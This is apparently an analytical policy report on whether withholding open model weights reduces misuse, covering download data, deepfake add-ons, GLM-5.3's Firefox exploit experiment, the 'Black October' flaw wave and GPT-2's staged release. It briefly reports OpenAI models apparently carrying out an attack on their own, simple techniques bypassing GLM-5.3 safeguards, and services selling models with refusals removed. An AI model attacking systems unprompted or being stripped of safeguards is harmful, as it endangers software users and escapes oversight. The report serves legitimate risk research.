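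Different sources can report very different totals. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba said Qwen had over 3 billion downloads in six months and more than 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives in a report that month, which Constellation Research quotes. Alibaba may have included other websites or used a looser definition of a derivative. By the end of November, Hugging Face's count had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report.

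### Similar scores, very different numbers of users

By May 2026, gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads in Lambert and Brand's data. DeepSeek R1-0528, one of the competing models in OpenAI's safety comparison, had 8.8 million, although it had come out more than two months earlier. The two models had scored fairly close together on several of OpenAI's biology tests, so those scores did not predict the more than fourfold difference in downloads.

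Size explains part of this, since gpt-oss-120b runs on a single chip and DeepSeek's model needs several. To correct for size, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth most popular model in its size class at the same age. On this measure, gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 after six months. DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7, both capable Chinese models, stayed below 1 for as long as Lambert and Brand tracked them.

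OpenAI's release may have reached many people who would never have tried a DeepSeek model, or most of its users may have switched from other open models. The release would have added new users of open models only in the first case, and download counts can't distinguish the two. A survey asking people what they had used before would help more than additional download data.

How easily people switch models seems to depend on what they use them for. Lambert and Brand also have data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. In January 2025, Meta's models handled 37.4% of the text processed by the leading open models on OpenRouter. By August, no Meta model was in the monthly top ten, and the data cover only those ten. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash came out in December 2025 and had a 27.2% share by January 2026.

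People who adapt models switched more slowly than OpenRouter's users. Meta's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024 and was still 11% in February 2026, six months after its models had dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten. This makes sense because a customer of a hosting service can often switch by changing a line of code, while someone who has tuned a model has to repeat the training and check the results. Longpre and colleagues consider OpenRouter's users too unusual to represent all users, but the contrast is large enough to take seriously.

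A scammer who only needs a model to write emails can probably switch models as easily as OpenRouter's customers do, so withholding B would barely affect them if A is already public. A criminal group that has built its tools around A may find switching difficult, but withholding B isn't necessarily more useful in that case, since the group might keep using A even if B came out.

Download totals mostly reflect small models, so they are weak evidence about the models that worry governments. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese report on Hugging Face's August figures, models with under a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads among models of known size. Models with over 100 billion weights, which include every leading model in the hacking tests, account for 1%. Habits people formed with small models may not carry over to large ones.

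### What turns weights into something people can use

Model weights are useful only to someone who has a place to download them, software that can load them, a chip that can run them and some idea of how to use them. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* describes how Chinese companies learned in 2025 that raw performance was no longer enough to win users. Alibaba and Zhipu began building engineering systems around their models as well as publishing the weights.

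Licences matter to businesses. Lambert notes that GLM-5.2 has the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. Companies that sell access to Kimi K3 need a separate agreement once revenue exceeds $20 million. Such a condition might persuade a hosting company to offer a different model, but a criminal can ignore it. Even honest users don't always keep to the original terms. Laufer and colleagues examined about 320,000 pairs of parent and derivative models and found that in 15% of them the derivative had a different licence, usually a more permissive one.

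Documentation matters more to beginners, and it gets worse as people adapt a model. On average, a derivative's description was about half as long as its parent's, and roughly 30% of derivatives had descriptions containing phrases that suggest a program wrote them. A company that publishes a model with a thorough manual may therefore help people who could not have used an equally capable but badly documented derivative.

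Hosting is easy to overlook because Hugging Face provides so much of it. In August 2026, the American research institute Ai2 (2026) announced that Hugging Face would roughly triple Ai2's storage to nearly two petabytes and lift the usual limits on download speed. Ai2 publishes its training data and many intermediate versions of its models, which researchers could hardly use if each download took weeks.

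Other people do much of the remaining work. Some groups specialise in compressing models or converting them to formats that run on ordinary computers. Longpre and colleagues found that three such groups accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models. Another group, Unsloth, publishes versions that are ready for further training. Hugging Face, as quoted by Constellation Research, ranks it as the third-largest source of derivatives. The chip companies Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 models in the first seven months of 2026, many adapted to their own hardware.

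A developer therefore can't make its weights much safer by publishing them without tools, because others will usually supply the tools if enough people want the model. Newer labs such as Z.ai and Moonshot produce some of the best open models, but Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* compares the adoption of their models to a rounding error. Even a good model attracts fewer volunteers to compress it, explain it and fix its problems if it has few users.

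If A has a large community and B has none, publishing B may add less risk than its scores suggest, at least at first. If A is capable but hard to run, a well-supported B could bring in many new users, most of them honest. The software that lets a fraudster run a model at home also lets a hospital keep patient records on its own machines and a security team examine confidential code. A company that includes this software in its estimate of the risk should also include it in its estimate of the benefit.

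### Why Stable Diffusion 1.5 lasted

People have adapted open image models on a large scale since Stable Diffusion came out in 2022. Longpre and colleagues found that image generators of this type rose from under 1% to 20% of Hugging Face downloads within a year. Volunteers built libraries of artistic styles for Stable Diffusion, often using LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

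Many people kept downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5 after better models were released. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) report in *Deepfakes on Demand* that it had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face around the end of 2024. Its successor, Stable Diffusion XL, had roughly 2 million, and Flux.1-dev, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, had 1.1 million.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 also appears twice in Longpre and colleagues' list of the ten most downloaded models from August 2024 to August 2025. Its two entries had a combined 3.5% of downloads, while the top individual entry, DeepSeek R1, had 2.8%. The list only covers models uploaded during that year, so both Stable Diffusion entries must be new copies of the 2022 model. They show how copies remain available after the original page is gone, but they are weaker evidence of real use, because the researchers excluded older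 uploads to avoid counting automatic downloads, and this filter doesn't exclude new copies of an old model.

None of these studies surveyed users about why they stayed with 1.5. Existing add-ons are a likely reason, because a LoRA file only works with a base model whose layers it fits. Someone who had collected fifty styles for Stable Diffusion 1.5 would have to find or train new versions for Flux, which has a different internal design. Version 1.5 is also much smaller, so it runs on cheaper graphics cards. Some people may also have been satisfied with its pictures.

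People also keep downloading older text models. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) report more than 500 million downloads in 2025 of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, which both came out in 2024.

The continued use of Stable Diffusion 1.5 weakens the case for filtering dangerous material out of later models. It suggests that people may keep using an unfiltered model after better ones appear, as long as it is good enough for their purposes.

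### What Flux added to the trade in deepfakes

Hawkins and colleagues studied models that people had adapted to produce pictures of particular real people. They began with Civitai, a site for sharing image models, where uploaders can tag a model "Celebrity". By the end of 2024, 34,439 models had this tag, and together they had been downloaded 14.9 million times. Some depicted people who were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

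Making such a model had become easy. Guides and descriptions on the site suggested that 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and about 15 minutes could be enough. But most people seem to have used models that others had made. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the celebrity models, and one account had uploaded 975 of them.

New uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. To see which base models people were using, the team took a second sample of models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names and labelled each by hand. The table gives the results for Civitai, where the sample contained only LoRA add-ons with at least 250 downloads.

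| Civitai sample | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Add-ons in the sample | 7,119 | 3,072 |
| Add-ons meant to depict real people | 799 (11%) | 1,085 (35%) |
| Downloads of those add-ons | 759,049 | 721,705 |

Flux had been available for only about five months, but its deepfake add-ons had almost as many downloads as those for Stable Diffusion had received since late 2022. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this to better pictures and cheaper customisation. Across both sites in the study, 96% of the deepfake models depicted women.

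The sample probably overstates Flux's importance. Before Flux, uploaders had less reason to put "SD" in a model's name, so a search by name would miss many of the older Stable Diffusion add-ons. The 721,705 downloads in the Flux column equal only about 5% of total downloads for all models with the celebrity tag.

The jump in uploads is harder to explain as Flux replacing Stable Diffusion, which should have changed the mix of base models but left the monthly total on its earlier path. Better training software or growing interest in deepfakes could also have caused the jump, and there is no comparable site without Flux to check against. A useful next step would be to see whether the most active uploaders made fewer Stable Diffusion models after August or kept making as many and added Flux models.

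Stable Diffusion 1.5 kept more monthly downloads than Flux, even though Flux attracted so many new add-ons. In Laufer and colleagues' data, Flux.1-dev had more direct derivatives than any other model on Hugging Face. People who adapt models may have moved to Flux early, while people who only use the results may have stayed with Stable Diffusion 1.5 because it worked with the add-ons they already had. The people who adapt models matter a great deal for this kind of misuse because a few thousand uploaders supplied millions of downloads.

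Hawkins and colleagues group the Stable Diffusion versions together, so we can't tell from their figures whether Stable Diffusion XL increased the number of deepfakes or just improved them. The figures are also better evidence about the effect of better models than of equal ones, because Flux improved on what people already had. A company whose image model was no better and no easier to adapt could reasonably expect its release to have a smaller effect.

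Even these downloads, which come closer to misuse than most, don't show how many harmful pictures people made, since one download could lead to none or to thousands. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", but uploaders had reason to hide a sexual purpose because Civitai bans sexual images of real people.

### Saxe's argument about GLM-5.2

Attackers may care much more than ordinary users do about the records that closed services keep. Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that these records had held attackers back. An attacker who used Claude or GPT had to create fake accounts and talk the model into helping. If the company or the police later discovered the account, its history could reveal the attacker's methods, goals and victims.

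According to Saxe, Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 removed that risk because the model was the first open one that many people considered good enough for long, largely independent tasks. Anyone with eight H200 chips could run it without a company watching. Saxe expected criminals to train away its refusals and sell private access to one another, as they already do with malware and stolen passwords. He proposed getting the best closed models to defenders quickly instead of restricting them.

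Part of this was overstated. Saxe cites reports that GLM-5.2 matched or nearly matched GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 at relevant kinds of work, but in CAISI's tests it was far behind GPT-5.5 at building exploits. The argument can still hold, since an attacker might accept a weaker model in return for privacy. Wanting control over one's tools is also normal, and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) lists it among the reasons for the growth of open AI in general.

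If Saxe is right, developers have another reason not to count closed models as fully available when they judge an open release. But the argument gives the next developer less reason to withhold weights. Once attackers can run GLM-5.2 in private, a second open model of the same quality gives them no extra privacy unless it runs on hardware that more of them can afford.

Testing this is difficult because misuse on a private machine leaves no company records. If reports of misuse at closed companies fell after June, attackers might have given up or moved to private machines. A count of confirmed attacks has the same weakness.

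Other evidence would be more informative. Computers that police seize from criminals could show which models the criminals were running and when they switched. Prices on criminal marketplaces could show whether buyers pay more for a private copy of GLM-5.2 than for a stolen account with a better closed model. Buyers should pay more for the private copy if privacy matters as much as Saxe thinks.

A reader commented under the essay that DeepSeek V4 was already public and, in their experience, very capable, yet didn't seem to catch on with attackers as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had. If privacy were the main obstacle, some attackers should have moved to DeepSeek in the spring. The reader suspects that the model was too hard to run privately and that hosting companies could monitor anyone who rented it. The model's poor results in AISI's long attacks may also explain why it didn't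 catch on.

Kimi K3.1 Pro now allows a better comparison, because it is much stronger than GLM-5.2 but about four times the size. If attackers rent it from companies that keep records, they care less about being watched than Saxe supposes. If they stay with a smaller GLM model they can run themselves, that would support Saxe's argument.

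## Incident records after capable weights became public

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August 2026, two weeks after launching the model. By then, Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release for more than four months. The following autumn was the first chance to see what happens when anyone can download a model with hacking skills roughly similar to Mythos Preview's.

### The argument that an open Mythos would have been "fine"

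*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) reprints Nathan Lambert's argument from around the start of October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos's weights had come out in April. GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that made Mythos alarming, and its weights had been public for over a month, with little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert expected an open Mythos to cause a clear increase in security incidents, but thought it would look more like "an acceleration than a step change in risk".

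Lambert, who builds open models, had been more cautious earlier. In an April essay for Interconnects, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert called the case of an open model at Mythos's level "more nuanced" than earlier scares about open weights.

The warnings Lambert quotes also date from April. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said "it would be an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic wrote that such capabilities would soon spread and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos", which Lambert considers a more reasonable description.

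Lambert treats these warnings as a falsifiable prediction, but they are hard to test. Anthropic gave no date and said only that the harm could be severe. Lambert's "fine" allowed for a clear increase in incidents, so a bad month could fit both views. Nobody had said in advance how many attacks, or how much money lost, would prove either view wrong.

GLM-5.3's release is also a poor test of what would have happened in April. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Some of those flaws would have been available to attackers in April but were gone by August. If the autumn was quieter than Wiblin feared, the months of withholding may partly explain why. GLM-5.3 was also slightly worse than Mythos Preview at building exploits.

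### "Black October"

A few weeks after Lambert's prediction, so many serious flaws became public that people began calling the month "Black October". *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists eight sets of flaws and incidents from about one week, including a batch of Linux vulnerabilities that someone posted in the wrong group chat.

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many of the world's websites, got the most attention. They let an attacker run their own code on someone else's server (remote code execution). Two security teams had found them independently: Calif, working within OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, and Wiz, part of Google Cloud. According to Silcock, the teams used the closed models GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon.

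An audit had already found one of the flaws in 2024. The PHP Foundation had not fixed it because the foundation had bigger concerns, couldn't agree on a fix, and knew of nobody who could turn the theoretical problem into a working attack. Silcock writes that AI models are good at turning such problems into attacks, even when they start from a vague description.

The finders had planned to reveal the flaws on 22 October, once a fix was ready. A forum post revealed the flaws' existence two days early, and PHP brought the fix forward to the 21st. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) said that morning that nobody had reported an attack. Silcock writes that attackers were already exploiting the flaws by the time the fix came out. The PHP Foundation blamed Calif for leaking a video of the exploit and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours early.

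GitLab, which many organisations use to store and manage their code, patched two flaws with the highest possible severity score in October, according to eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026). Customers who had installed the fixes of 12 October had to update again. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that the second flaw affected self-managed versions going back 12 years.

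At least one attacker tried to use a GitLab flaw against a well-known target, Alpine Linux, which makes a small operating system. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) reports that Alpine rebuilt its server after the attempt, then discovered that upgrading GitLab alone had not fixed a flaw in the underlying Ruby software.

Silcock cites critics who thought the alarm was exaggerated. They say that AI models tend to produce "exploits" with unrealistic assumptions, such as a server that will already run any code an attacker uploads. Much of the disruption came from site owners who shut down their own servers as a precaution. These shutdowns were harmful, but they differ from the theft or sabotage that people had feared from an open Mythos.

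On 30 October, Lambert largely stood by the prediction but was "nervous about it". Lambert now doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive change that the whole software industry would have to make. Lambert also gave more credit to AI safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that emergency response teams were strained, which Lambert took as a sign that the system was working. The strain could equally mean that a few more emergencies at once would have overwhelmed the teams.

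Lambert was writing when news broke of a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but didn't give it much weight because thieves had been robbing that industry for years.

### Epoch AI's test on Firefox

The strongest evidence about GLM-5.3 itself comes from an experiment in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). When programmers fix a flaw in open-source software, the corrected code is often public days before users receive the update. An attacker can read the fix, work out the flaw and attack people who still have the old version. The experiment tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this without human help.

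GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information available when each version came out. For each version, it built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer even if the visitor clicked on nothing. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12. Computing cost about $1,000 per successful attack.

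That price excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of the environment. An amateur with $1,000 might therefore fail to repeat the result unless someone shared the setup.

They also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google Chrome, and none worked. On the most recent Firefox versions, every successful attack relied on a second flaw that nobody had made public. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the Firefox release of 27 October. The fix should make future attacks of this kind harder.

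Both browsers now ship updates every week. If a model needs two days to build an attack and starts on release day, the attacker has about five days before the next update, and longer against people who are slow to install it. The attacker still has to get people to visit a malicious page, which Lambert cites as one reason an exploit doesn't automatically lead to harm.

None of the companies that hosted GLM-5.3 for the experiment, including Z.ai, blocked it. Ament and colleagues had described the task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved like real attackers. Fasano and colleagues similarly used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts. Those techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The Firefox attack therefore didn't require running the model privately, though publishing the weights allowed other companies to host it.

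Ament and colleagues don't say whether open models will help attackers or defenders more overall. They show that an attacker could have done this in September, but not whether anyone did.

### Which models attackers were using

Threat reports from AI and security companies can sometimes answer that question. Google published two in the first half of 2026, both before GLM-5.3 came out.

In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers using AI for reconnaissance, deceptive messages and malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* says a North Korean group used Gemini to profile valuable targets. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026), Google also found malware that requested new code from Gemini while running.

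The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on investigations of break-ins as well as on Gemini. Larsen (2026), in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, highlights its finding that Google had, for the first time, identified criminals using a zero-day exploit that it believed they had developed with AI. Google examined the exploit but could only infer that a model had helped.

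Gemini appears so often in these cases because Google can see the requests people send to its own model, and because malware that contacts Gemini reveals which service it uses. Anthropic could likewise see requests to its own models when it wrote the two reports that Saxe cites, on "vibe hacking" and on the first espionage campaign run largely by AI. Private use of GLM-5.3 leaves no such record, so counting the models named in threat reports would make closed models look more popular with attackers than they are.

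Some companies sell access to open models with the refusals removed, and their logs, if they keep any, could show how many customers use these models for attacks. The show notes for *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026) link to two such companies, Abliteration.ai and Morph.

In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads this as an admission that they can no longer keep powerful hacking tools away from malicious people. The warning came two months before GLM-5.3's weights became public, so it isn't evidence of what effect their release had.

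An incident can also involve both open and closed models. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* that Hugging Face had used the open model GLM-5.2 to contain an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on their own. Anyone tallying incidents would have to count this one against closed models and credit an open model with helping the defence.

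### Competing explanations for the wave

Defenders had been finding old flaws in large numbers since the spring, so the release of GLM-5.3's weights in August may not explain the wave that followed in October. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai had used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 vulnerabilities, some about 40 years old, in 269 software projects. Z.ai did this before the weights were public.

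Attackers were also exploiting new flaws quickly before the weights were public. On 20 August, *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) described attacks on a flaw that let outsiders alter or delete public projects. Three weeks later, after the weights were released, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reported similarly fast exploitation of a different flaw. Two cases can't establish a trend, but they show why a fast attack in September isn't good evidence that GLM-5.3 was responsible.

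| Possible explanation | What we should see if it is right | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders are using AI to clear out old flaws | Security teams report most of the flaws, and attacks rise much less than disclosures | Calif and Wiz found the PHP flaws; Glasswing partners found over 10,000 others |
| Attackers are using GLM-5.3 | Attacks rise after late August, especially on software it can break, such as Firefox | Ament and colleagues showed that it is possible |
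| Attackers are using closed models | AI companies find the attackers in their own records | Google found attackers using Gemini before the wave |
| People are reporting flaws more, or more loudly | Headlines and disclosures rise faster than losses | PHP's flaws caused a panic before most people knew how they worked |

These explanations can all be partly true. The first is the best supported for the flaws at the centre of the wave, because we know who found the PHP ones and which models they used. The second is plausible for some of the attacks that followed. Once PHP's fixes were public, an attacker could have given them to GLM-5.3, much as Ament and colleagues did with Firefox's. The attacker could also have used a closed model or worked by hand, and a server's log of the attack wouldn't show which method they used.

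The number of disclosures is a poor measure of harm. Suppose researchers disclose 1,000 serious flaws in the spring, and attackers exploit 50 of them before a fix is available. In the autumn, researchers disclose 3,000 and attackers exploit 60. Disclosures have tripled, but the number of exploited flaws has risen by only a fifth, which suggests that defenders are finding most of the extra flaws. If attackers had exploited 150 in the autumn, they would be keeping pace. In mid-2026, Saxe thought defenders were using AI to fix flaws far faster than attackers were exploiting new ones, but gave no figures.

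Disclosure can also create risk for people who don't update. On 20 October, the security company Mallory counted about 884,000 internet-facing machines that reported running PHP 8.1 or older, versions that no longer receive fixes. If the October flaws affect those versions, an attacker with any capable model could keep exploiting them for years.

### Data that would separate them

A Lawfare commentary argues that restricting Mythos or GPT-5.5 to trusted users for 90 days would probably achieve little. It suggests that governments first gather evidence on how many unknown flaws each new model uncovers, how severe they are, whether the number is rising, whether companies are fixing them, and what people can find with older and open models. The last of these is the most useful here, because if GLM-5.2 could have found the same flaws in June, GLM-5.3's release made less difference than the dates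 suggest.

Researchers could test part of this now by giving several open models the 2024 audit's description of the PHP flaw, keeping them offline and seeing which could turn it into a working attack. GLM-5.3's weights date from before the October disclosures, so it can't have learned the answer from them. If an open model released in the spring also succeeded, GLM-5.3 would have added little to attackers' ability to exploit that flaw.

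To learn what attackers did, investigators would need to record more about each break-in: whether it began before or after a fix became public, what the victim lost, and any evidence that the attacker used the model. They would also need figures from before August, collected in the same way.

Until such data exist, advocates of open release can fairly say that nobody has publicly tied a disaster to GLM-5.3's weights. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two months is a short time and private use is hard to detect. Critics can point to the Firefox result as proof of a serious new ability, but closed models found the most prominent flaws in the wave, so critics shouldn't count all of it as harm from open models.

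### What a second open model would add

Even a perfect record of GLM-5.3's victims would not show the next developer how many attacks releasing a comparable model would add. Suppose attackers use open model A in 100 successful break-ins every three months. In the three months after model B comes out, investigators trace 75 break-ins to A and 30 to B. If the total would otherwise have stayed at 100, B added only five break-ins, and most of its users had switched from A. If A's count had also stayed at 100, B would have added all 30.

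Nobody has figures like these for real models. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November makes them harder to collect, because investigators now have to distinguish GLM-5.3 from another strong open model. But the release also makes a useful experiment possible, since Ament and colleagues could run both models on the same browser versions. They noted that early test results suggested Kimi K3.1 Pro might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

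GLM-5.3 has already succeeded every time on the six Firefox versions, so another model could only do the job faster, more cheaply or with less preparation. Withholding an equally capable model would therefore have done little to protect users of those versions. Chrome is a better test because GLM-5.3 failed there. If Kimi K3.1 Pro could break into Chrome for $1,000, its release would have given attackers a capability they couldn't get from GLM-5.3.

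## Decisions to withhold weights that others had matched

An attacker who can already download a suitable model loses nothing when another company keeps an equal one private. Any remaining benefit of withholding has to come from how other people respond or from what the company learns while it waits. This could happen in four ways, each of which requires a specific party to act differently.

| Possible benefit | Who has to notice | What they would do differently |
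|---|---|---|
| A precedent for stronger models | Whoever next builds a dangerous model with no public equal | Delay and test it, when they would otherwise have published at once |
| Proof that restraint is possible | Rival developers and governments | Rivals hold back too, or governments require delays they had thought impractical |
| Time for defenders | Security teams and people who maintain software | Fix more flaws before the release than they otherwise would |
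| The option to release later | The company itself | Change its plans if it learns something unexpected |

The precedent set by withholding a model is the hardest benefit to measure because it affects later decisions about other models. Suppose a company withholds model B, and two years later the developer of a far more dangerous model follows its example. An estimate of the harm B might have done would not include that benefit. The responses of rivals and governments should be easier to see, since companies announce release dates and governments publish rules.

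Extra time protects defenders only against whatever B does better than A.

A company that withholds weights can still publish them later, even if nobody else notices that it withheld them. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model, B, has a dangerous skill that the open model, A, lacks, in which case publishing would do £300 million more harm than good. A two-month test would show whether B has the skill, and each month of delay would cost users £10 million. Testing first costs at most £20 million and avoids £30 million in expected harm, so the company should wait. If the chance is only 5%, the expected harm is £15 million and the company should publish now. The option to publish later has no value if the company would publish regardless of the test result.

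### GPT-2 and its copies

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, called the decision to withhold the model an experiment. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give AI researchers time to discuss what they should publish. It thought the field would eventually need publication norms, which people in biotechnology and cybersecurity had long debated.

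| Date in 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 February | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and publishes only the smallest version, with 124 million weights |
| May | OpenAI publishes a version with 355 million weights |
| June | Connor Leahy announces a copy of the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, then decides not to publish it |
| August | OpenAI publishes a version with 774 million weights |
| Late August | A team at Brown University publishes OpenGPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights |
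| 5 November | OpenAI publishes the full model |

OpenAI itself made a form of the substitution argument in May, when it published the 355-million-parameter version partly because it believed many others could already train a similar model.

Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained the copy in about a week on computers that Google provided for free. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy promised to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to. The project had taken about 200 hours of work and cost €600 to €800.

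Leahy changed course within days, after talking to OpenAI staff and another safety researcher. The conversations didn't persuade Leahy that GPT-2 was especially dangerous. Leahy's reasoning was almost entirely the argument from precedent, that someone would eventually build an especially dangerous model and researchers should get used to respecting one another's safety concerns before then.

Leahy decided to withhold his model before an equivalent of the full GPT-2 was public. OpenAI said in August that nobody had yet released a model of that size. His decision is therefore not an example of withholding a model that the public already had.

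The copy was also much worse than the original, despite having the same number of weights. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 109.47, compared with 8.63 for GPT-2. In the *Addendum*, Leahy doubted that the copy was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could download. Leahy still kept it private, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model, and partly because publishing it would have undermined the message. Withholding the copy kept very little from people who might misuse it and was mostly symbolic.

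In late August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, published a full-size model that predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. They estimated that training it from scratch would cost $50,000 at cloud prices. They argued that OpenAI's strategy worked only if such models were hard to copy, and that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had shown that they were not. They also thought publication would help people detect machine-written text, because large language models were the best tools for detecting it.

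More groups had held back than this suggests. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and in August none had yet published a full-size copy. Some may have had no interest in publishing. But only one group has to publish to undo the restraint of all the others. If six groups decide independently and each has an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all six do is only 26%.

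### OpenAI's last ten weeks

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for about ten weeks after OpenGPT-2 came out. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported the full model's release on 5 November. OpenAI acknowledged that other developers had released larger language models since August, but said it had kept to its original plan in order to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

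The concern about precedent makes some sense. If OpenAI had published the day after the Brown team did, anyone who disliked a future delay would have learned that they could end it by copying the model and putting the copy online. OpenAI instead finished its schedule, which showed that a company can keep to a plan after someone else has matched its model.

The wait also gave OpenAI time to reconsider the release. In August, the company had said that its partners' findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plans. Researchers at Cornell University then found that people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version. The small difference made OpenAI more inclined to publish. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI found no strong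 evidence of actual misuse. A worse result could still have stopped OpenAI's release, but a similar model was already public by then.

Several developers imitated the staged approach before OpenGPT-2 appeared. Hugging Face kept a large version of its GPT-2-based model private, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington did the same with Grover, a similar text generator. AI21 Labs, a start-up, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its model and pointed out that this was the same size as the public versions of Grover and GPT-2.

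AI21's decision shows how withholding weights can affect companies that follow the public baseline. While OpenAI held back its larger models, AI21's rule kept it from publishing a larger one too. Once the baseline rose, the same rule would have allowed AI21 to publish a larger model. The last ten weeks of OpenAI's withholding could not have had this effect, because OpenGPT-2 had already raised the baseline to 1.5 billion weights.

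Opinions at the time were divided. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Nvidia engineer Chip Huyen said the staged release wasn't particularly useful for a model so easy to copy, but might set a precedent for later projects. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, argued that researchers would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was creating one.

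GPT-2 has become an awkward example. Willison notes in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) that anyone could by then train a similar model for about $20, and that much larger ones were public. Looking back on the decision to withhold GPT-2, Clark compared forecasting AI risks to timing a financial market, because a person can be right about what is coming and wrong about when. If people remember GPT-2 as a false alarm, they may take the next warning less seriously. A company that wants to set a precedent for withholding weights should probably choose a model whose danger it can demonstrate.

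### EleutherAI's case for release

Leahy later helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build and publish models like GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2. InfoQ (2021) attributes the group's public justification for doing so to Leahy, who had argued two years earlier for withholding weights.

EleutherAI gave three main reasons for releasing model weights. First, some safety research, such as work on how models function internally, requires the weights of a large model. Second, the group estimated that "more than 99%" of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI's paper showed how simple such a model was to build. Third, restricting language models would not fix the underlying weaknesses in how people judge information, just as banning Photoshop would not have.

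EleutherAI kept part of Leahy's earlier position. It said it would not release an unprecedented model, such as one with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what it might do. GPT-3 had existed for some time without a catastrophe, so EleutherAI was confident that models of its size could not end the world.

EleutherAI used a very loose idea of substitution, pointing to models that well-funded organisations had trained, whether or not ordinary people could download them. It argued, without giving data, that the most dangerous 1% of actors probably cause over 99% of the damage and could get such models anyway. The claim seems plausible for weapons but less so for spam or deepfakes, which take little skill.

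Leahy also told VentureBeat that the falling price of convincing digital content would "not be meaningfully derailed whether we release a model or not". If that is true, nobody's restraint changes much, so withholding a model has little value as a precedent. In 2019, Leahy had hoped it might have such value.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights about two weeks later. The company attributed the delay to clear "dual-use risks" in the model's hacking skills, which attackers could use as well as defenders. It planned to spend the time on safety evaluations and stronger safeguards while selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings.

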